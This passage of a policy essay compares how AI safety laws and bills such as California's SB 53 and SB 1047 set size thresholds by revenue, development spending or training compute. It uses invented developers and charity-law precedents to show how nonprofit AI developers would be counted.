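# How AI laws measure the size of a developer, and what this means for nonprofit developers

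## What can be measured when a law asks how large an AI developer is

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have written rules for the organisations that build the most capable AI models. The rules address dangers such as models that give expert help in making biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks without human direction, or evade their developer's control. They typically require developers to publish a safety plan or report serious incidents, and some bills also require outside audits. In the American laws and bills, the heaviest duties usually fall only on large developers. These texts therefore need a size test, which limits a legal duty to organisations above a set threshold on some measure, such as revenue.

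American lawmakers first identify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and whoever has trained one, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that also exceeds a size threshold is a large frontier developer. In California's *SB 53* (2025), that threshold is gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

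AI laboratories are hard to compare by size because they get their money in very different ways. Some sell subscriptions. A pre-revenue developer has little or no sales and relies on investors. A nonprofit developer, which may not distribute profits to owners, usually relies on donations, grants or public funds. Laboratories with similar models and budgets can therefore be classed as very large or very small, depending on what the legislature chose to measure.

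### Ability to pay and likelihood of harm

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts entities above that value under more scrutiny. Two of its examples from older law show why a legislature might want one. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the US wage and hours law, exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from record-keeping duties because paperwork weighs heavily on a small firm. The Federal Reserve applies extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets because the failure of one could damage the whole financial system. Revenue is used here as a sign of whether a business can bear the cost of complying, and assets as a sign of how much harm a bank could do.

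AI legislation mixes the two. California's legislators were mostly concerned with ability to pay. They wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and they told a state agency to review the definition every year so that it fits "well-resourced frontier developers". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, focuses more on risk. An official at the Department of Commerce could raise the bill's revenue and spending thresholds, and would have to set them where they best separate developers whose activities present catastrophic risk from those whose activities do not.

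Revenue is a better measure of whether a developer can afford to comply with a law than of how dangerous its models are. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that a company with enough revenue can hire lawyers and accountants. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with an interest in sparing start-ups from regulation. Their point is sound, but a company with no sales and billions from investors can hire the same lawyers. Revenue is a weaker sign of danger because a model can do harm before anyone has paid to use it, for instance if thieves copy it or its developer relies on it internally.

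Spending on development is more closely related to risk, since it pays for the research and computing power that dangerous abilities come from. But this relationship is also loose. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build a highly influential and potentially risky model, and money spent on failed experiments raises the total without making any model more capable.

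### Three invented developers

Three invented laboratories make the differences easier to see. Each has trained a frontier model, and each has the same figures every year.

- Developer A earns $800 million from sales and spends $600 million on development, $350 million of it on compute. For simplicity, it has no outside funding.
- Developer B has raised $4 billion by selling shares. It earns $5 million and spends $1.2 billion on development, $800 million of it on compute.
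- Developer C is a nonprofit. It receives $700 million a year in donations and grants, earns $10 million and spends $650 million on development, $400 million of it on compute.

B could keep this up for a little over three years before its $4 billion ran out.

### What each measure includes

Sales revenue is what customers pay for goods and services, such as subscriptions, licences or access to a model. Turnover is the British and European term for this kind of income. Gross income, in British charity law, is roughly all of the year's income, including donations and grants. Gross revenue, the term in the American texts, is income before costs are deducted. Whether it includes donations depends on the law, and neither SB 53 nor the House bill defines it. This makes no difference for A and B, but C's gross revenue is $10 million without donations and $710 million with them. Older laws that had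 to measure the size of charities do not all treat donations the same way.

Money from investors is not income under any of these definitions. When B sells shares, the capital it receives appears on its balance sheet, and its revenue stays at $5 million. A loan is not income either, because the borrower has to repay it. The example leaves out interest on unspent capital, which is not sales but may well be gross revenue. At 4%, $3 billion would earn $120 million a year.

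Training cost is the price of the computing power used to train one model. Development spending is everything an organisation spends on building AI over a period, including research, staff and computing power, and it can be far larger. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of the true cost of a model comes before the final training run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. Their extreme case is a small model that DeepSeek made by further training one of Meta's. The last run probably cost less than $1,000, but they estimate that all the related research at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. These estimates come from an interested party, but training cost would be a poor guide to an organisation's budget even if the gap were much smaller.

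Legislators can define development spending in different ways. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper adds that a law could count only spending on compute, which would leave out salaries and many other costs. The House bill's definition lists development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but not the cost of running a finished model for customers. It also disregards accounting treatment, so a developer cannot reduce its total by spreading a purchase over several years in its books.

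The last two measures, funds raised and headcount, are simpler. Funds raised is the total that investors have put into a company over its life, so it does not show how much money is left. Headcount is the number of employees. US workplace safety rules use it to exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be relatively small by this measure.

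| What the developer receives | Sales revenue or turnover | Gross income | Training cost or development spending | Funds raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity investment | No | No | When spent on it | Yes |
| Loan | No | No | When spent on it | Only if debt counts |
| Donation | No | Yes | When spent on it | Only if gifts count |
| Grant | Only if it pays for a service | Yes | When spent on it | Only if gifts count |
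| Donated computing time | No | Usually, at an estimated value | Depends on the wording | Rarely |

Donated computing time is the hardest item to count. Charities commonly record a gift in kind at an estimated value, as both income and an expense. The House bill, however, counts amounts "paid or incurred". A laboratory that uses someone else's machines for free pays nothing for them and arguably incurs nothing, so a large training run could add little to its total. A law that valued the computing power at market rates would count the gift in full.

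The table below shows the size of the three developers under each measure. Two rows depend on the assumptions that the final training run takes a tenth of a year's development spending and that all development spending other than compute goes to staff at $500,000 a person.

| Measure ($ million, except staff) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales revenue or turnover, one year | 800 | 5 | 10 |
| Gross income, one year | 800 | 5 | 710 |
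| Gross income, three years | 2,400 | 15 | 2,130 |
| Development spending, one year | 600 | 1,200 | 650 |
| Development spending, three years | 1,800 | 3,600 | 1,950 |
| Compute spending, one year | 350 | 800 | 400 |
| Training cost of one model | 60 | 120 | 65 |
| Funds raised from investors, total | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Development staff (people) | 500 | 800 | 500 |

A is 160 times the size of B by sales, but half its size by development spending. C spends slightly more than A on development every year, yet its sales are an eightieth of A's.

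### When a developer can know, and who can check

A measure may fit its purpose and still be hard to use. Bommasani and colleagues list three practical considerations: how early anyone can determine the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it. California's legislators included nearly the same list in SB 53 for the state agency to consider when it reviews the definitions.

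Companies already record their revenue, and a developer knows last year's figure soon after the year ends. Planned spending is available even earlier, but developers can easily revise their plans, and outsiders have difficulty seeing them. Developers can also estimate training compute before training starts, yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that when regulated organisations alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may conclude that it does not.

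### Design choices

A law can measure a model, by its training compute or training cost, or an organisation, by its revenue, spending or headcount. Each kind of test can partly make up for a weakness in the other. Model tests become outdated quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, gives the computation used for pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as poor vetting of staff or the theft of research secrets, do not lie in any particular model. But an organisation test alone would cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. A law that first requires a frontier model, and then a certain organisation size, excludes a supermarket chain with billions in sales.

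The period measured also differs. SB 53 uses a single calendar year, while the House bill uses the total for the preceding 36 months, recalculated every month. A longer period makes the result depend less on a single expensive training run, but it also makes a given dollar threshold easier to reach. None of the three invented developers would reach a $1.5 billion spending threshold in one year, but all three would over three years. The longer period makes less difference for a laboratory that doubles its spending every year, because its three-year total is only 1.75 times its latest year's spending.

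Both texts also add the figures of affiliates, meaning organisations that control the developer, are under its control or share a controller with it. Without such a rule, a developer could spread its research costs over several companies and keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such evasion would be obvious among so few firms, and they note that corporate, labour and banking law already have ways to treat linked companies as one. The rule also means that a laboratory with no sales of its own meets a revenue test if it belongs to a company with large sales in another business. The figures of a minority investor in B or a donor to C would not normally be counted unless that investor or donor controlled the laboratory. The House bill covers only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, omits a parent that owns the developer directly, while SB 53 covers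 both direct and indirect control.

Finally, a law can combine two measures. A joint test, which the House bill uses, covers developers that have both enough revenue and enough spending. An alternative test covers developers that have enough of either. Compared with using one measure alone, a joint test can only shrink the group of developers under the law, and an alternative test can only enlarge it.

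Suppose the thresholds were $100 million in yearly revenue and $500 million in yearly development spending. A passes both the joint and alternative tests. B fails the joint test despite spending $1.2 billion, but passes the alternative test. C passes the joint test only if donations and grants count as revenue. It passes the alternative test on spending alone, however its donations and grants are classified.

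## Before AI laws: how size tests counted charities and how organisations responded

Legislators decided how to measure the size of charities long before they wrote rules for AI, and they reached different answers. Laws about trade and employment often count only sales, so an organisation funded by gifts looks small. Laws that supervise charities usually count gifts too, because they exist largely to protect donors. Developer C, the hypothetical nonprofit with $700 million a year in donations and grants and $10 million in sales, would be large under some of these laws and small under others.

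### Two laws on modern slavery

The UK and Australia both require large organisations to publish a yearly statement about slavery and forced labour in their operations and supply chains. The duties are nearly the same, but the two countries count different kinds of income when deciding whether an organisation is large enough to be covered.

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 (*Transparency in supply chains etc*) applies to commercial organisations that supply goods or services and have a turnover of at least £36 million, a threshold set in regulations under the Act (UK Government, 2015). Turnover means what an organisation and its subsidiaries earn by providing goods and services in their ordinary activities.

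Charities are not automatically exempt. Under the Home Office's official guidance, *Transparency in supply chains* (2025), an organisation with mainly charitable or educational aims is in scope if it engages in commercial activities and its turnover reaches £36 million, whatever it does with the profits. The guidance does not mention donations, but the definition of turnover seems to exclude them, since a donor who gets nothing in return has not bought any goods or services. The law firm Anthony Collins also considers donations, legacies and grants to be generally excluded if the donor receives no service or benefit. On this reading, a charity with £500 million in gifts and £10 million in sales would not have to produce a statement. A grant for research that the funder wants may count, because it looks much more like a sale.

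The Australian Government's *Modern Slavery Act 2018* (2018) sets its size threshold at consolidated revenue of at least A$100 million. Consolidated revenue is the total revenue of an entity and everything it controls, calculated under the accounting standards even if they would not otherwise apply to that entity. An Australian entity can meet the threshold without being commercial or selling anything.

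Whether donations count therefore depends on accounting standards. Australia's charity regulator, the ACNC, lists grants, donations, bequests, gifts in kind and even volunteers' time as examples of a charity's revenue. This guidance is for the ACNC's own classification of charities by size, but it refers to the same accounting standards. However, revenue only includes income from an organisation's ordinary activities, and BDO, an accounting firm, quotes the Australian standard-setter's view that whether a nonprofit's income is also revenue depends on the facts. An organisation that raises money from donors every year can hardly claim that donations fall outside its ordinary activities, so C would have to report. An organisation could more easily argue that a single unexpected bequest is not revenue.

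The choice between these two measures determines whether a lot of charity revenue is counted. The ACNC's *Australian Charities Report* on the 2024 reporting year puts charities' total revenue at A$239 billion, of which 34.6% came from sales of goods and services, 49.4% from government funding and 6.2% from donations and bequests. Some government funding pays for services and might count as turnover in Britain, but a sales measure would still miss a large part of the sector's revenue. About 0.6% of the 53,641 charities in the data, or roughly 320, had revenue of A$100 million or more.

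Donations can also vary widely from year to year. One charity received A$4.9 billion in a single gift in the 2023 reporting year. Philanthropy Australia's *Some good news in ACNC's Charities Report shows importance of sector* identifies the recipient as the Minderoo Foundation group. Total donations to Australian charities fell from A$18.9 billion that year to A$14.8 billion the next. A test based on one year's revenue would count such a gift in full in the year the charity records it and ignore it the year after, even if the charity takes ten years to spend it.

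Both Acts add the figures of an organisation's subsidiaries or controlled entities but, unlike the American AI texts, leave out those of its parent.

### Charity law and the charity tax return

Charity law in England and Wales uses gross income to decide which charities must register, have their accounts independently checked or have a full audit. In the decade after 2015, for example, a charity generally needed an audit once its gross income passed £1 million. The Charities Act 2011 defines gross income as a charity's gross recorded income from all sources, so a charity with large donations and no sales counts as large. Ignoring donations would make little sense in a law that supervises fundraising charities. The main exception is an endowment, a gift that the charity must keep as capital, which does not count as gross income when it arrives. Any part that the charity later converts into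 spendable income does count.

The US tax system has a similar measure. Most public charities pay no income tax but file a yearly information return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Nonprofits with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ (Heiss and Ye, *How Does Reduced Reporting Burden in 990-EZ Impact Nonprofits' Financial Health?*). A charity that reaches either limit must file the full form, so this is an alternative test.

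The revenue limit is based on gross receipts, which are money from all sources before expenses. Marx (2018), in *The Cost of Requiring Charities to Report Financial Information*, notes that contributions, gifts and grants are the largest component of gross receipts. C's donations alone would require it to file the full form. Gross receipts can exceed what most people would call income, because they include the full proceeds of selling assets. If C kept spare cash in bonds and sold $50 million of them to pay its staff, the full $50 million would count, even if C had paid $50 million for them.

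Free computing time may not count towards a nonprofit's measured size. St.Clair (2016), in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Regulatory Thresholds*, notes that IRS rules exclude donated services from contributions, while ordinary American accounting standards recognise some of them. If a cloud company let C use its machines for free, the gift could appear in C's audited accounts but not on its tax return.

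American states also supervise charities, and their measures are less uniform. When St.Clair was writing, 26 states required some nonprofits to file audited accounts. Many of them, including Florida, Illinois and Michigan, based the threshold on contributions alone. Under such a rule, a museum funded by ticket sales counts as smaller than a charity that raises the same amount in donations, the reverse of the British modern slavery test. New York instead uses gross annual revenue and support, which includes fees as well as contributions and grants, according to the Dyson Foundation, a grant-maker in the state.

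California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004 requires audits of charities with at least $2 million in gross revenue, not counting government grants for which the government already requires an accounting. This exclusion would be pointless if gross revenue didn't include grants. So in at least one California law, "gross revenue" includes money that isn't payment for a product.

### Employment and privacy law

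The US Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets minimum wage and overtime rules, covers a whole business if its yearly "sales made or business done" reach $500,000. For nonprofits, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #14A* (2015) excludes donations in cash or in kind and most membership dues from this total, as long as the organisation uses them for charitable work. Only revenue from activities with a business purpose, such as running a gift shop, counts towards the $500,000.

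An opinion letter from the U.S. Department of Labor (2008) shows how this works for an animal shelter with about $414,000 in revenue. The department left out donations and ordinary membership dues because they were not sales or business done. It counted adoption and sterilisation fees, since pet shops and kennels compete for the same customers. It also counted interest and dividends. On this approach, the interest a laboratory earns on unspent donations would count even though the donations would not.

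Even when a nonprofit reaches $500,000, the size test covers only the employees who work in its commercial activities. C's $10 million in sales is well above that threshold, so the Act would protect staff who sell access to its models. The size test would not cover its researchers if their work was purely charitable, though an employee whose own work involves interstate commerce can qualify separately. Congress also chose to cover some kinds of institution at any size, including hospitals, schools and government agencies.

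The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 avoids the question of donations by defining a business as an entity that operates for the profit or financial benefit of its owners. To be covered, a business must also have gross revenue above $25 million, an amount the state adjusts for inflation, or meet one of two tests based on how much personal data it handles or sells. A charity therefore normally falls outside the Act, however much it receives or sells. The main exception is a charity that controls or is controlled by a covered business, shares its brand, and receives consumers' data from it.

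The table applies all six laws to C as if it operated in each place.

| Law | Measure and limit | C's figure ($ million) | Does the duty apply to C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Modern Slavery Act | Turnover, £36 million | 10 | No |
| Australian Modern Slavery Act | Consolidated revenue, A$100 million | 710 | Yes |
| Charity law, England and Wales | Gross income, several limits | 710 | Yes |
| US Fair Labor Standards Act | Sales or business done, $500,000 | 10, plus any interest | Only for its commercial work |
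| US Form 990 (full version) | Gross receipts of $200,000, or assets of $500,000 | 710 or more | Yes |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Gross revenue or data use, for-profit businesses only | Irrelevant | No |

The UK and the Department of Labor reach the same figure for C. The British definition produces it through a sentence about goods and services. The American statute has no such sentence for nonprofits, so the department had to develop its own interpretation over several decades. In the 2008 letter, it acknowledged that neither the Act nor its regulations specified how to treat the shelter's categories of revenue.

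### How economists detect avoidance

A size test gives organisations near the limit a reason to stay below it. Economists look for this with a method called bunching estimation. They count the organisations in each narrow band of revenue. Without a limit, the counts should change smoothly from one band to the next. If organisations are deliberately staying below the limit, there will be more than expected just below it and fewer than expected just above it.

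To estimate the size of the response, a researcher fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands close to the limit, and uses the curve to predict what those bands would have looked like. The excess number of organisations, divided by the number the curve predicts per dollar of revenue, gives the average reduction:

average reduction ≈ excess organisations below the limit ÷ predicted organisations per dollar

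Suppose the curve predicts one charity for every $5 of revenue, and there are 260 more charities just below the limit than predicted. At that rate, 260 charities would cover a revenue range of $1,300 (260 × $5). If every charity responded in the same way, the extra charities would be those that would otherwise have had revenue up to $1,300 above the limit.

The calculation measures the size of the response but not how charities ended up below the limit. A charity may have stopped raising money, which makes it smaller in a lasting way, or it may only have moved a payment into January or written a lower number on the form.

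### Charities near reporting and audit limits

Marx studied the filing threshold for Form 990 using IRS data for 1990 to 2010, with more than four million yearly observations of public charities. For most of that period, a charity had to file this long form, rather than a shorter one, if its gross receipts exceeded $100,000 or its assets exceeded $250,000. The IRS estimated that the long form took 260 hours and the short form 164. Marx calculates that if the extra work took 100 hours and cost $13 an hour, no charity should report receipts between $100,000 and $101,300, because it would have more money left after filing costs by staying at $100,000.

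The standard method suggests that the average charity near the limit reduced its reported income by $750 to $1,000, or about 1%. Marx learned more by following the same charities over time. Some moved income between years. Others filed late or not at all when they first had to use the long form. They made up a larger share than the charities that bunched below the limit, and were missing from the data for 1.5 years on average. Charities that were already above the limit did not reduce their income to get back below it, so the burden seems to have come mostly from learning to file the long form.

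Marx concludes that some charities also actually gave up income. The IRS raised the limit in steps in 2008 and 2009, so charities faced some of the limits only once. A charity that had only postponed or misreported income would have had no reason to stay small after the limit moved, but Marx found that fewer charities grew past these points even in the long run. Charities with low expenses and few assets relative to their income were the most likely to hold down their receipts.

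The policy advice depends heavily on the method. In Marx's model, lowering the limit is worthwhile if each extra report is worth more than $55 to society, whereas the standard method would put this figure above $750. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018), a companion paper, shows that the usual estimates go wrong when organisations drop out of the data or face the same limit year after year, and that they overstated bunching among charities. The $750 to $1,000 estimate is therefore probably too high, while a count of bunching alone would miss the charities that did not file.

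St.Clair studied a more expensive requirement. Until 2014, New York required charities that solicited donations to have an independent accountant review their financial statements if their revenue exceeded $100,000, and to have a full audit if it exceeded $250,000. St.Clair used tax data from 2005 to 2012 on 30,841 New York charities and compared their revenue distribution with that of 396,836 charities elsewhere in the US. This comparison is useful because any nationwide clustering at round numbers would appear in both groups. He also excluded years in which the IRS limit was the same as one of the state's.

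Charities near the review limit reported about $1,300 less revenue than he would otherwise have expected, or 1.3% of that limit. Those near the audit limit reported about $1,400 less, or under 0.6% of that limit. His estimates do not separate revenue that charities gave up from revenue they did not report. New York later raised the limits several times. According to Barclay Damon's *New York State Not for Profit Reform Signed into Law* (2013), the audit limit was to reach $1 million in 2021.

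Charities respond less when the limit depends only on contributions. *Regulatory Thresholds and Compliance with Audit Requirements* compared state audit limits using tax returns from 1989 to 2015, and found much more bunching below limits based on total revenue than below limits based on contributions. One possible reason is that a charity has more ways to adjust a total that includes fees and sales. Another is that charities want to look popular with donors. Charities also adjust their net assets because donors read the figures, though no law makes them do so. Homonoff, Spreen and St.Clair (2019), in *Balance Sheet Insolvency and Contribution Revenue in Public Charities*, found that charities inflate their net assets to keep them just above zero, that those most dependent on contributions do it more, and that the practice brings in more contributions.

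### Businesses in Spain and France

Companies show the same pattern. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, studied Spanish companies near €6 million in annual revenue, above which a special tax unit monitors them more closely. Crossing that limit does not change a company's tax rate, but it raises the chance that officials will notice something wrong. Applying the bunching method to company accounts, they found a clear excess of firms just below the limit. The excess was larger in sectors where sales leave more of a paper trail, and where closer monitoring would therefore be most likely to expose unreported sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that the firms were largely avoiding tax enforcement. If they are right, much of the apparent shrinkage came from firms reporting less revenue than they earned.

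In France, the limit is based on headcount, which is also part of the EU definition of small enterprises. A firm with 50 employees must take on several duties that a firm with 49 does not have, including setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on all French firms between 1995 and 2007 to estimate what these rules cost. The estimate combines a model in which more productive managers run larger firms with the observed excess of firms just below 50 employees and the shortage above it.

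The cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These losses are large for a rule that affects firms of one particular size, and the estimates assume that firms really did employ fewer people. Part of the gap may again come from how firms reported their size. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the headcounts in firms' tax returns with payroll records and found much less bunching in the payroll records. If firms did under-report, the model's estimate of lost output is too high, and more firms escape their legal duties than if they had really stayed small.

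Regulators need different remedies for these two kinds of response. Real shrinkage results from having a limit at all, and better enforcement does not reduce it. Officials can catch false reporting by checking the figure against another source, such as payroll records, customers' invoices or a donor's own tax return. Moving income from December to January is usually legal, and the most direct remedy is to measure income over more than one year.

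### What carries over to a dozen AI developers

The bunching method would not work on frontier developers because there are too few of them. A dozen companies are not enough to fit a smooth curve, and one laboratory just below a limit could be there by chance, so a regulator would have to look at each case individually. Each case also matters more, because one frontier developer in twelve is a large part of what an AI safety law is meant to oversee, while one charity in 20,000 avoiding a form makes almost no difference to what the public knows about charities.

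The small size of the charities' response is partly reassuring. At a $500 million limit, a response of 1% would be $5 million, and few laboratories are likely to be that close to the limit in any given year. Avoiding the limit also has a limited financial benefit. If compliance would cost a developer $5 million a year and each dollar of lost sales would cost it 50 cents in profit, it would have reason to give up at most $10 million in sales to stay under the limit. A developer $30 million over the limit would therefore comply.

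Fast growth makes it even harder to stay small. If a developer earned $450 million last year and its sales double each year, it would have to give up $400 million in sales this year to stay at $500 million. The French firms could stay at 49 employees for years because they were growing slowly or not at all. Investors also expect a young AI company to show rising sales, just as donors expect a charity to look solvent, and this discourages the company from reporting less.

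The charity studies may understate the problem in other ways. The charities were avoiding paperwork and accountants' fees. AI developers might also want to avoid publishing their safety plans or letting outsiders see how they work, and they may value that secrecy at far more than the cost of writing a document. Spain is a closer comparison, since the firms below €6 million were avoiding attention from officials. Large developers also have better lawyers and more complicated finances. They can place sales in a joint venture or have a partner collect customers' payments and pass on a share. St.Clair cites research by Onji (2009) on Japanese companies that incorporated parts of their business separately to stay below a limit for value-added tax. Marx thought charities near $100,000 had little reason to split up, because each new charity would need its own tax exemption and small organisations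 lose a lot by dividing. A company with thousands of employees and dozens of subsidiaries does not face the same obstacles.

Failure to file is much less of a worry. Among charities it mattered at least as much as bunching, but a well-known laboratory with a model on the market cannot easily escape a regulator's notice for 18 months. A laboratory that has not released anything could do so more easily, particularly if only it knows how much computing power it has used.

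None of these studies covers a limit on development spending, which creates different incentives. A company that gives up sales loses money, while one that cuts development spending saves money but does less research. For a developer racing its competitors, the lost research is probably the greater sacrifice. It is easier to change who pays than to cut research. For example, an investor could supply computing time directly instead of giving the developer cash to buy it.

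The studies also do not measure what happens when a law exempts nonprofits altogether, as California's privacy law mostly does. An organisation can avoid such a law by becoming a nonprofit, whatever its revenue. That is a drastic step for a company with shareholders, but less so for founders who have not yet decided how to raise money. They could place the research in a nonprofit and the sales in an affiliated company.

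The timing of revenue is the easiest thing for a laboratory funded by donations to change. The charities in Marx's data had to influence many small payments, while C might depend on two or three donors who would be happy to help. Under American accounting standards, a firm promise of $900 million counts as revenue when the donor makes it, even if the money arrives over several years. If the donor instead promised $450 million now and made the rest depend on a research milestone, the second half would not count until C met the milestone. If that happened in a later year, C would stay below a $500 million limit in both years, provided it had little other income.

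## 2023 to 2024: thresholds based on training compute and training cost

The first thresholds for advanced AI were based on the model, regardless of its developer's finances, so they did not require a definition of income. A charity and a listed company with identical models would have had the same duties.

### Compute thresholds in the US and the EU

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and how the model had performed in tests designed to provoke harmful behaviour. The Secretary of Commerce had to decide which models this applied to. Until then, the threshold was 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

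The order also required reports from any company, individual or other organisation that had a large computing cluster. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre. A cluster running at 40% of that maximum would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The government would therefore have known about any single site that could train a reportable model in under a month.

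Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, knew of no model above the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations at the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so that threshold may never have applied to anyone.

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models that appeared to exceed it. Crossing it also has a different legal effect. *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, track serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

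A provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

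*Beyond FLOPs*, a commentary by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, points out that the EU and the US chose different compute thresholds without giving reasons for either. It also notes that compute thresholds still appear elsewhere in federal law. A Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI prohibits certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 operations and requires notice of others involving models above 10^23.

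In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give two reasons for using compute thresholds: more training compute generally produces a more capable model, and training a leading model costs so much that a high threshold leaves out small companies, universities and individual researchers. A compute threshold therefore works as a rough test of a developer's size, although it measures only the training of a model. The test becomes less accurate over time because the threshold stays at the same number of operations while the price of an operation falls.

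### Why SB 1047 added a training cost

When State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, it used only a compute threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A May 2024 draft, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, developers could have reached that level for less money, so the bill would have covered smaller and smaller organisations.

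The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dropped this standard and added a cost threshold. It covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) using at least 3×10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million.

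To reassure start-ups, the bill's supporters wrote on their website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have few or no new duties because the requirements applied only to models costing more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have set a new compute threshold, but according to the law blog Inside Global Tech, it could not have changed the cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not have extended the requirements to a model that cost $50 million to train.

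A developer would have needed to know before training started whether the bill covered it, because by then it would have needed protections against theft, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol. From 2026 it would also have needed a yearly independent audit. So that developers could tell in advance, the bill calculated training cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

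This was a notional price, because a company would have used the same market rate whether it owned its chips, rented them at a discount or borrowed them for free. Donated computing time would therefore have counted in full. Salaries and purchased data would not have counted.

Legal form also made little difference. The bill applied to companies, individuals, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization", so it covered nonprofits but not government laboratories. Coverage had little to do with income, as the three invented developers show. If they paid market rates for their final training runs, the cost is $60 million for A, $120 million for B and $65 million for C. Only B's model is covered, although B has by far the lowest revenue.

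New York's legislature later used the same two thresholds in its first frontier AI bill and extended them to models trained on the outputs of a covered model.

### What 10^26 operations cost

To price a training run, a developer has to convert operations into hours of chip time:

cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, for years a standard chip for training AI, performs roughly 4×10^14 useful operations a second when it runs at 40% of its peak speed, with the rest lost while chips wait for data or for each other. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. The bill covers this training run if a chip-hour costs $2, which brings the total to $139 million, but not if it costs $1.40, which brings the total to $97 million.

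The $2 price is a round number for illustration. Actual prices depend on the chip, the provider and the length of the contract. Readers can compare a current price with the break-even price, which is $1.44 per chip-hour under these assumptions. A newer chip may cost more per hour but less per operation, so its break-even price is higher.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost at 3×10^14 useful operations a second | Cost at 4×10^14 | Cost at 8×10^14 |
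|---|---|---|---|
| $1.40 | $130 million | $97 million | $49 million |
| $2.00 | $185 million | $139 million | $69 million |
| $3.00 | $278 million | $208 million | $104 million |
| Break-even price | $1.08 | $1.44 | $2.88 |

The left-hand column could describe the same chip as the middle one, used by a developer whose software keeps it busy only 30% of the time. At $1.40, the bill covers this developer but not its more efficient competitor, even though both trained with the same number of operations and nothing about their models explains the difference.

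The phrase "average market prices" was also open to interpretation. A developer could have averaged over old chips or new ones, and over hourly rentals or three-year contracts. If reasonable estimates ranged from $1.40 to $2, the developer's choice of estimate would have determined whether a run of exactly this size was covered.

The uncertainty only matters near the threshold. A run of 10^27 operations costs $972 million even at $1.40, and no plausible averaging method would bring that below $100 million. Falling computing prices would have a larger effect in the long term. If computing became ten times cheaper than in the $2 example, a developer could perform about 7×10^26 operations before reaching $100 million, so the cost threshold would have replaced the compute threshold in practice. The yearly inflation adjustment would have raised the limit further. This is sensible for a law meant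 to spare small organisations, but cheaper chips do not make a model trained with 7×10^26 operations any safer.

The price of a chip-hour would hardly have mattered under the fine-tuning rule. At the same chip speed, 3×10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which cost less than $10 million only if each chip-hour costs less than 48 cents.

### The governor's objection

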